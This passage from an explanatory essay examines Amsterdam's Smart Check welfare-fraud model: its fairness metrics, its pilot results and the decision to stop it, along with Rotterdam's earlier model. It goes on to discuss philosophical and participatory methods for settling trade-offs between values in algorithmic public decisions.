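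The city's data-protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city on welfare, opposed it. After three meetings with the Smart Check team, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop.

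The council objected to inputs such as year of birth, which it considered discriminatory. It also thought processing so much personal data was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it worried that the city was using algorithms on citizens without democratic control. *Slimme Check* (Openresearch.amsterdam, 2024), the city's account, says the team removed potentially discriminatory variables, took more care to show that it used personal data responsibly, and then continued the project.

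That answered the complaint about inputs but not the one about the project itself. In judging proportionality, the council weighed the whole system against the small amount of fraud, while the city compared it with the existing process. The city argued in the register that a more accurate model would subject fewer people to needless investigations. It had a point, since caseworkers already read every file and the model was also looking for honest mistakes that could lead to debt. But nobody knew yet whether the model was more accurate, and the city's argument depended on that.

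An account from Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the elected city council, supported the complaint about democratic control. She said that councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, and that officials were informing them rather than asking for their vote.

### Which wrong flags to equalise

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

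How unfair the model looked depended on the measure. These are Lighthouse's figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

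By the measure in the second row, Dutch applicants have grounds for complaint, because a flag on one of them was more likely to be mistaken. The city chose to equalise the measure in the third row, which Lighthouse calls the false positive share. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation does harm, so each group should bear an equal part of that burden. They rejected the second-row measure because they thought it reflected the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups.

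This choice was reasonable, but it was less demanding than requiring equal false positive rates. The table implies that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would have met the city's standard exactly. But among applicants who needed no investigation, it would have flagged 37% of those who were non-Dutch and 28% of those who were Dutch.

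To correct the bias, the engineers reweighted the training data. For people with a non-Western nationality, they gave less weight to cases that had deserved investigation and more weight to cases that hadn't. They did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. They did not try to correct any other gap. The false positive shares of the two groups became almost equal, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

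As side effects, the gap in how often flags were wrong grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people. The theorems on trade-offs between fairness definitions rule out only exact equality, and a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

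The analysts also checked the caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do before replacing people with software. The table shows which groups each process wrongly flagged more often.

| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, on live applications | Dutch | Women |

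### Nearly 1,600 live applications

The pilot ran for a few months in spring and summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer. The chance that a flagged application needed investigating barely changed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

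The city's evaluation was more favorable. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about false positives is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse's findings. If half the flags were correct in both cases, caseworkers flagging 110 of the 1,600 applications would wrongly flag 55, and a model flagging 160 would wrongly flag 80. The city may have meant that a slightly smaller proportion of flags were wrong, which can be true even when the number of wrong flags rises. Lighthouse's account is more convincing because Lighthouse published the underlying data.

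The city could have avoided the argument by having caseworkers screen all 1,600 files without seeing the model's flags. According to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left nothing to compare it with. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications, but an official who checks a flag already knows what the model concluded.

The city may be right to call the results on bias "inconclusive." Suppose half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 40 of the 800 men. If the rate for women were 22% higher, the model would have wrongly flagged 49 of them. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a third of the time. If the model wrongly flagged many more people overall, the same 22% difference would be stronger evidence of bias. Either way, a pilot of this size could reveal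 a large disparity but not rule out a moderate one.

### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that the pilot was over. The city had required that the system not discriminate, even unintentionally, and Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it met that condition. Groot Wassink later explained that it would have been very hard to defend an algorithm that turned out to contain enormous bias. The council endorsed the decision on 17 April 2024.

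A few weeks earlier, Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had advised the city on its algorithms, had recommended stopping. He argued that the system unavoidably risked automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk.

No trial can prove that a system is entirely free of bias, so the city had to decide how much certainty to require. The mayor and aldermen had just promised to discuss this with the council. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), their October reply to the city's audit office, they accepted that they themselves should decide on the fairness of algorithms and agreed that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in algorithms. The proposals were due in the first half of 2024, by which time the pilot was over.

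De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, pointed out that stopping was also a choice, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than human officials. Amsterdam plainly held its model to a higher standard than its caseworkers. In a 2024 draft letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not wholly prevent bias in handling applications because everyone has it. He planned to supplement checks prompted by suspicion with random ones to find out how much bias affects enforcement.

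In a blog post on the case, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) suggests assigning a value to each good and bad outcome, checking whether the total is better than under the existing procedure, and compensating people whom the system wrongly classifies. This is a better test than demanding that every disparity be zero, which he calls a false intuition. But Smart Check would probably have failed it too. It led to more investigations and was hardly any better at choosing whom to investigate, so the city had little benefit to set against the risk. The defenders' complaint about double standards is fair, but it would have mattered much more if the model had worked.

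The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the forecast savings had been right, Smart Check would have earned that back within three months. IJmker and a colleague wondered whether the money would have been better spent on staff to make personal contact with residents. Bodaar, who had helped start the project, said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

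### Rotterdam's earlier model

A comparison with Rotterdam shows what Amsterdam's precautions achieved. From 2017, Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to choose existing welfare recipients for re-examination. According to Lighthouse Reports (2023), the model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments. Officials used it to rank about 30,000 recipients and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. In its Algorithm Register entry, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city denies that the model used age, but the journalists had obtained the model itself.

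When reporters ran invented profiles through Rotterdam's model, one of the highest-risk profiles was a non-Dutch mother struggling for money, and her score rose if she was young and spoke little Dutch (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The city suspended the system in 2021 after a critical outside ethics review, the Pulitzer Center reports, and later gave up on a replacement because it could not rule out bias.

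In the end, neither city could show that its model was fair. Amsterdam reached that point in a few months, but Rotterdam took more than four years, during which people faced investigations because of their scores.

### Faults in the model and objections to its purpose

Some of Smart Check's problems were technical, and the simplest was the excess of flags. Lighthouse thinks that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. The mismatch between the training data and live applications shows why, and engineers could have calculated its effect before the pilot. If half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of live applications did, and the two sets were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9%. Flagging people at 9% makes sense only if missing a problem is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation,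 which is the reverse of what the city intended.

The city could also have foreseen that 1,600 applications were too few to settle whether the system was biased, and that correcting for nationality might shift the burden to another group. De Zwart had warned that reweighting could leave, for example, women with a migration background worse off. Amsterdam had once used a scorecard that counted parenthood as a risk factor, and Lighthouse had found Rotterdam's model biased against parents. Yet Amsterdam did not include parenthood in its own bias analysis. The apparent reversal of bias between the tests and the pilot would have been much harder to predict, and Lighthouse offers no firm explanation.

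Better engineering would not have met the Participation Council's main objection. Its members had distrusted the existing process for years, so a model that only performed as well as the caseworkers offered them little. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind prices, constant demands for paperwork and officials' suspicion of the people they served. The council had put its objection in writing a year before the pilot, when the city could still have changed the project's purpose easily.

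De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Such a system could have the same technical faults, but a false positive would lead to an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit from an investigator.

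## Ways of settling conflicts between values

A better model couldn't have settled De Zwart's question, because it was about purpose. Preventing overpayments and reaching people who miss out are both good aims, and a city with one budget has to decide how much of each to pursue.

Many philosophers think people face such choices because there is more than one ultimate value. This view, called value pluralism, owes much to Isaiah Berlin, who argued in the 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* that goods such as liberty and equality can conflict, and that choosing between them can mean a real loss even when the choice is right. Monists, who think there is only one ultimate value, disagree. A utilitarian, for instance, would say that privacy and prompt payment matter only for what they add to people's welfare, so the city has a difficult calculation to make but faces no conflict between ultimate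 values.

### No common measure does not mean no rational choice

Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. This doesn't make every choice between them arbitrary. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that people easily compare a great deal of one value with a trivial amount of another. For example, no one needs an exchange rate between postage and hunger to see that a design that saves €10 in postage but leaves 500 families without money for a month is worse than one that pays them on time.

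Closer cases are harder. Suppose one design ignores applicants' old debts and finds 160 errors, while another uses the debts and finds 180. After careful thought, the councillors judge neither design better. If the two were exactly equal, finding one more error would make the first design better. But the councillors would probably still judge neither better. So the designs were not equal, even though neither was better than the other.

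Philosophers interpret such cases differently. Joseph Raz took them to show that some options cannot be compared, and John Broome suspects that "better than" is vague. Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that the options can be compared and are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

On any of these views, the council can still reason badly. It could pick a design that is worse than another on every value. It could also make a series of choices that each look defensible but leave it with a worse design than it started with. Suppose it adopts the private design that finds 161 errors, switches to the one that uses debts because neither is better, and later switches to the private design that finds 160. To avoid this, it has to remember what it gave up and why. Chang suggests that when options are on a par, people can commit themselves to one and so gain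 a reason to stay with it. A council commits other people as well as itself, so it also needs a fair way to do so.

### Weights, minimums and priorities

Suppose the city scores three designs from 0 to 10, first on preventing overpayments and then on sparing honest applicants. The designs score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). There are three common ways to choose.

| Method | Design it selects | What it assumes |
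|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | One of the extremes | A gain on one value makes up for a loss on the other at a constant rate |
| Minimum of 3 on each value | (4, 4) | No gain elsewhere makes up for falling below the minimum |
| Strict priority | One of the extremes | Any gain on the first value outweighs any loss on the second |

No weights ever select the middle design. If the first value has weight w and the second 1 − w, the designs score

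10w, 4 and 10(1 − w).

Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so one of the extremes always scores at least 5. Yet neither extreme beats the middle design on both values, and many people would reasonably prefer the middle one because they think the first few points of protection for honest applicants matter more than the last few. A weighted sum of these scores can't express that preference, but a formula that adds their square roots can. It gives the middle design 4 and each extreme about 3.2.

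Running each extreme in half of the city's offices, as a defender of weights might suggest, would give an average of (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both values. But an honest applicant whose file goes to the wrong office would get no protection, despite the higher average.

Weighted sums also depend on the scales used to score each value. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the (10, 0) design wins by 6 to 4. If an engineer scores protection for applicants on a scale of 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, the (0, 10) design becomes (0, 20) and wins by 8 to 6. The engineer has then reversed the council's decision without changing its weights.

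With a minimum standard, most of the judgement goes into setting the minimum. A minimum of 3 leaves one design, a minimum of 5 leaves none, and a minimum of 0 leaves all three. A design that scores (10, 2.9) fails a minimum of 3, even though most people might prefer it to (4, 4). When several designs pass, the city needs another rule to choose among them. Engineers often maximise accuracy subject to a limit on the gap between groups, which makes fairness a minimum and accuracy the goal. Maximising fairness subject to a minimum accuracy could select a different system.

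Strict priority would choose an option that scores 10 on the first value and 0 on the second over one that scores 9.9 and 9. That is hard to defend when the difference of 0.1 might be a measurement error. Strict priority makes more sense when people don't trust officials to weigh values honestly. Some legal prohibitions resemble it, and a rule against punishing people known to be innocent is safer without an exception for large savings. But whoever ranks the values and decides how finely to measure the first determines nearly every outcome.

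Cost-benefit analysis is a weighted sum, usually in units of money. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence*, accept it as one source of information but warn against basing a decision on it alone. They argue that values are vague and hard to measure, that numbers can hide controversial judgements, and that putting a price on something can change how people feel about it. These are good reasons to be wary of a single total. Still, when a city sets a threshold, it implicitly puts a number on a family's month without benefit, even if it refuses to state one.

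### Six questions for a bank

Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, try to bring such judgements into the open. They ask the decision-maker and the people affected to answer six questions:

1. How much does the decision-maker gain or lose from each kind of outcome?
2. How much do the people affected gain or lose?
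3. Which groups should be compared?
4. Who within those groups has an equal claim to benefit?
5. What pattern of benefits would be just?
6. How much should the decision-maker give up to come closer to it?

Four patterns from political philosophy could answer the fifth question. Egalitarians want the groups' benefits to be as equal as possible. Maximin makes the worst-off group as well off as it can be. Prioritarians add up the benefits but give more weight to those of worse-off groups, and sufficientarians want every group above some level. For example, if the benefits to two groups could be either (4, 4) or (5, 9), an egalitarian would prefer (4, 4), although both groups do better under (5, 9). Maximin would favor (5, 9).

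Their worked example is a bank that charges 10% interest and loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults. If p is the probability of repayment, the bank expects to make 0.1p − (1 − p) on each unit of money it lends, so it profits only when p is above about 91%. For applicants, the example assigns +10 to a loan they repay, −5 to a loan they default on, −1 to a refusal when they would have repaid, and 0 to a refusal when they would have defaulted. On those figures an applicant is better off with the loan when

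10p − 5(1 − p) > −p, that is, when p is above about 31%.

Everyone between 31% and 91% would therefore gain, on average, from a loan that a bank interested only in profit would refuse.

Imaginary representatives of the applicants decide to compare women with men, to count only people who would repay, and to use maximin. The fairness score is then the average benefit to women who would repay or to men who would repay, whichever is lower. Hertweck and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds on a German credit dataset. Most of the rules on the frontier between profit and fairness would have lost the bank money. Three of the profitable ones looked like good compromises, because raising profit a little more would have lowered the fairness score a lot.

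The framework offers no principled answer to the sixth question, as its designers say. Its benefit is that people can see the other five answers and object to them. The fourth answer here deserves an objection, because the representatives count only people who would repay, which removes the −5 for defaulting from the fairness score. The score reaches its maximum of 10 when everyone who would repay gets a loan, no matter how many other people the bank pushes into debt.

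The method has further limits. It is hard to compare how much different people gain, and Hertweck and colleagues only sketch how to get the answers from real stakeholders. They also assume that the model already exists, so the six questions come after someone has decided to use prediction and chosen what to predict.

### Working on tensions instead of principles

Whittlestone and colleagues think general principles such as "be fair" give little guidance until people try to apply them and find that they conflict. They therefore recommend studying tensions, the conflicts that arise when people pursue two values through a particular technology. One of their examples is a personalised insurance scheme that forecasts people's medical and care needs very accurately. It serves its customers well, but customers who learn they will need little care may stop supporting public services for people who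 need more, which would weaken solidarity.

They sort tensions into three kinds:

- In a true dilemma, the values themselves conflict, and no clever solution can satisfy both. Antigone, in the Greek tragedy, cannot both bury her brother and obey the king.
- In a practical dilemma, the conflict comes from current technology, time or money.
- In a false dilemma, a further option already exists, such as a better design or a delay.

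The right response depends on the kind of conflict. If the city can recover overpayments only by holding payments, it has a dilemma. If it can keep paying during the check and recover the money later, much of the dilemma was false. The conflict between an accurate model and one that officials can understand is usually practical, and on some data it has already disappeared. Whittlestone and colleagues treat the conflict between some definitions of fairness as more fundamental because it is mathematical.

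One recommended approach to true dilemmas is public deliberation, in which small groups of citizens work through a controversy with help from experts and moderators. The aim is a trade-off that people can defend in public and that respects the rights of those affected. For practical dilemmas, a government can accept a trade-off now, wait for better methods, or combine the two.

The weak point is deciding which kind of dilemma one faces. A vendor that would have to pay for a redesign has a motive to call the conflict unavoidable, and a campaigner has a motive to call it false. Whittlestone and colleagues mention companies that say privacy must be sacrificed but have not properly studied the alternatives. The city should therefore ask anyone who claims a sacrifice is necessary to show which other designs they tried.

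### What people put first

A city can use surveys to learn how the public would settle some of these conflicts. Bosri and colleagues surveyed 777 people in the United States in 2025. Each person considered one of four systems, which either chose job applicants or set prison sentences, mortgage interest rates or health-insurance premiums. They first rated a human and an automated assessment, then chose between competing protections, such as "security", which here means that staff would find it hard to manipulate the system.

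| Share of participants who | Prison | Hiring | Mortgage | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found human assessment acceptable | 46% | 76% | 73% | 49% |
| Found automated assessment acceptable | 33% | 44% | 46% | 48% |
| Put accuracy before fairness | 80% | 68% | 75% | 78% |
| Put accuracy before security | 60% | 72% | 74% | 68% |
| Put security before fairness | 60% | 49% | 67% | 55% |
| Put hiding who was in the data before fairness | 37% | 24% | 60% | 54% |
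| Put hiding the number of women in the data before fairness | 27% | 33% | 57% | 56% |
| Put hiding who was in the data before security | 51% | 43% | 67% | 52% |
| Put hiding the number of women in the data before security | 53% | 53% | 54% | 59% |
| Put preventing the recovery of records before security | 49% or 59% | 49% or 59% | 62% | 55% |

The last row is ambiguous because the paper labels two results as hiring, one of which is presumably for prison. In the sixth row, the paper's breakdown for insurance adds up to 61%, not 54%.

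Most participants put accuracy first in all four settings. Only the two choices between privacy and fairness differed significantly between settings. Participants mostly chose fairness for decisions about prison or hiring, and privacy for decisions about mortgages or insurance. Part of the reason may be what a leak would reveal. In hiring it would expose a criminal record, which some participants thought employers should know about, and in insurance it would expose depression. That can't be the whole explanation, because the results split the same way when the only secret was how many women were in the data.

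Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, compared the values that the public and AI practitioners consider important. After removing inattentive respondents, they analyzed answers from 516 people in a sample matched to the US census, 607 online workers and 140 AI practitioners. Asked to pick the five most important of 12 values, 76% of the census-matched sample chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity more often. They also rated most values less important than the public did.

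When fairness conflicted with performance, the public was almost evenly split and practitioners leaned more towards fairness. That difference was not statistically significant after controlling for the setting and for people's politics and background. The link with politics was clearer, with liberals more likely to put fairness first. People who said they had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to do so. A company therefore can't assume that its engineers share the public's priorities, or that it knows what a disadvantaged group wants without asking.

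In June 2019, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson, in *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, used an experiment instead of asking for a ranking. They showed 1,460 American adults a short description of a system that scored either children's risk of abuse or defendants' risk of missing their trial. Some descriptions added that the system was biased, that officials couldn't see how it worked, or that it lacked human responsiveness. Others mentioned no fault. Because they assigned the descriptions at random, differences in the answers show the effect of the fault.

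| Fault described | Change in feelings about the system | Change in trust | Change in expected service quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.5 | −1.3 | −1.6 |
| Lack of transparency | −1.1 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Lack of human responsiveness | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.7 |

All three scales ran from −10 to 10. Bias did the most damage among both liberals and conservatives, and there was no significant difference between child welfare and the courts. The order of the first two faults is less certain than it appears in the table, because the gaps between them are about half a point and each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. The effect of missing human contact might have been weak because its description sounded less serious.

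### How the question shapes the answer

Bias did the most harm in the experiment by Schiff and colleagues, yet most participants in the 2025 survey accepted bias to keep accuracy. These results are compatible because participants in the experiment never had to give up anything for fairness. People can dislike bias more than any other fault and still think that some ways of reducing it require giving up too much.

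In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, respondents put fairness before performance when a bank was using AI to judge loan applicants. But in the survey by Bosri and colleagues, 75% put accuracy before fairness when a lender was setting mortgage rates. The surveys differed in sample, year and wording. The first described fairness as treating all people equally and not reinforcing stereotypes, while the second described bias as a system that "favors brunettes".

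Bosri and colleagues chose hair colour so that people wouldn't bring in their views about race or sex, and the word "favors" so that they wouldn't feel pressed to give the respectable answer. Both choices are reasonable, but they make bias sound milder. Some participants said that favouring one group was better than marginalising one. As the researchers note, the two are the same when a lender has limited money or an employer has one vacancy. For example, a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men kept women out.

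The survey also fixed how much accuracy participants had to give up for fairness. They could choose among four systems, ranging from one that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that favoured nobody but was "highly incorrect". They had no neutral option. Most real choices are less stark. When the city equalised its false positive rates, for example, accuracy fell by one percentage point. The survey can't show whether people would accept that loss. The city would learn more by describing its actual designs to people, including how many families each would wrongly leave waiting.

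### Can a majority decide for a minority?

Even a well-worded survey gives every respondent equal weight, but most of them will never face the decision. Suppose stricter screening would save 900 residents €10 each a year and cost 50 honest applicants €200 each in late fees. A vote would approve it by 900 to 50, although the losses of €10,000 exceed the savings of €9,000. If the savings were €12 each, they would exceed the losses, but the 50 could still ask why they should each lose €200 so that others can save €12.

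Some participants in the 2025 survey reasoned like the 900, accepting favouritism because it affected few people and the system would still be right about the rest. This is a fair argument when avoiding favouritism would lead to many more mistakes, since those mistakes also harm people, but not when the same few people lose every time or the others gain very little.

Jakesch and colleagues doubt that consensus alone can justify a practical requirement. They suggest asking developers to explain any decision that goes against a widely held preference, which would let the public influence a design without dictating it. This seems right, but the minority needs a safeguard too, because a developer who follows the majority would never have to explain anything to the 50. A minimum standard could provide one. The city could first rule out any design that leaves an honest applicant without money for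 food or rent, and then let the majority's preferences choose among the rest. Giving the minority a veto over everything would go too far, since other people bear the cost of every overpayment the city misses.

### Designing with the people affected

Participation takes more effort than answering a survey, and gives people a chance to change their minds. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project in Montréal in which residents helped define what makes a street good. The software produced ratings and pictures of streets and made no decisions about individuals, so participants had less at stake than people applying for benefits would. But the project faced the same problem of combining values that people didn't share.

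In one study, 28 residents gave interviews, then rated and ranked images of streets, partly in small groups. They agreed more about visible features than about whether a street was inclusive. Structured discussion brought them closer together on some criteria, but disagreements remained. Mushkani thinks a city should record these disagreements and manage them openly rather than treat them as errors in the data.

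A larger project lasted two years and involved 30 community organisations. Participants came up with 634 concepts, which the project reduced to six criteria. They then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and the project used these comparisons to adjust an image generator. In 2,100 later judgements, residents preferred the adjusted generator 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times.

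Residents preferred the adjusted generator in 700 of the 1,000 judgements that expressed a preference, or 70%. That was only a third of all judgements, because more than half expressed no preference. Participation clearly moved the software towards what some residents wanted, but a benefit office that published only the 70% would be claiming a mandate it didn't have. Someone also had to decide which of the 634 concepts belonged together, and that person had as much influence as anyone who compiles a list of values.

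Yurrita and colleagues propose a way to organise such discussions for systems that decide about people. After choosing values, they bring together developers, auditors, experts in the field and the people subject to the decisions, and give each group information in a form it can use. In their life-insurance example, explaining a refusal could expose past customers' medical details. Developers and auditors could use software that shows which changes to an application would reverse the result. Doctors, insurance experts and applicants would get plain answers about why the system refused someone and what would have made it accept. Applicants could also see on a dashboard how the company uses their data.

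The proposal helps people argue about the same facts, which many consultations fail to achieve. Yurrita and colleagues admit that good communication doesn't resolve a trade-off by itself, and they had not yet tested the framework with users. They also found few tools for explaining measures of fairness to the people a system assesses. The largest gap is the lack of a rule for what happens if the four groups still disagree. If the company then decides, its developers and managers can hold out against the applicants until the discussion ends. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for instance, objected clearly but had no power to stop Smart Check. A city that wants a real negotiation has to say beforehand which decisions the participants can change and who breaks a deadlock.

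### Redesign, and deciding not to deploy

All these methods choose among options already proposed. Adding a better option can do more good than choosing more carefully. Suppose the city redesigns its form so that people with irregular hours make fewer mistakes, which both prevents overpayments and spares honest applicants. If this raises the middle design from (4, 4) to (6, 6), that design scores highest for any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Councillors who disagree moderately about the weights can then agree on the design, and only those who care much more about one value will still prefer an extreme design.

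Another option is not to use the system. Yurrita and colleagues treat whether to delegate a decision at all as a matter of human control, and whether a technology is desirable as a matter of public interest. Bosri and colleagues end by asking whether the drawbacks of the safeguards needed to make a system private, fair or secure outweigh its promised efficiency. Few teams ask these questions early enough, because by the time a model is ready for a fairness test, people have spent money and staked their reputations on it.

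The main objection is that refusing the software is also a choice, as the data scientist Loek Berkers pointed out when Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers it had found to be biased. A city should have to defend that choice like any other.

The best response is to score the existing process alongside the new designs. If the officials who now read the files score (3, 5), they pass a minimum of 3, and with equal weights they tie with the (4, 4) design. The council could then reasonably keep them because it knows their faults and would save the cost of switching. If they score (2, 2), they fail the minimum and do worse than that design on both values, so carrying on as before would be hard to justify. Even then, instead of buying the software, the council could retrain the officials, check files at random, or spend the money on helping people with the form.

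There are good reasons to hold a new system to a somewhat higher standard than the old process. A faulty model makes the same mistake in every office, whereas officials' mistakes vary, and a city that has let its experienced staff go can't quickly get them back. These reasons justify a trial, a wide margin for error and a way to return to the old process, but not a demand for proof that the software has no bias at all. Before the trial, the council can write down which results would lead it to adopt the system, and how it will deal with officials' errors if it doesn't.
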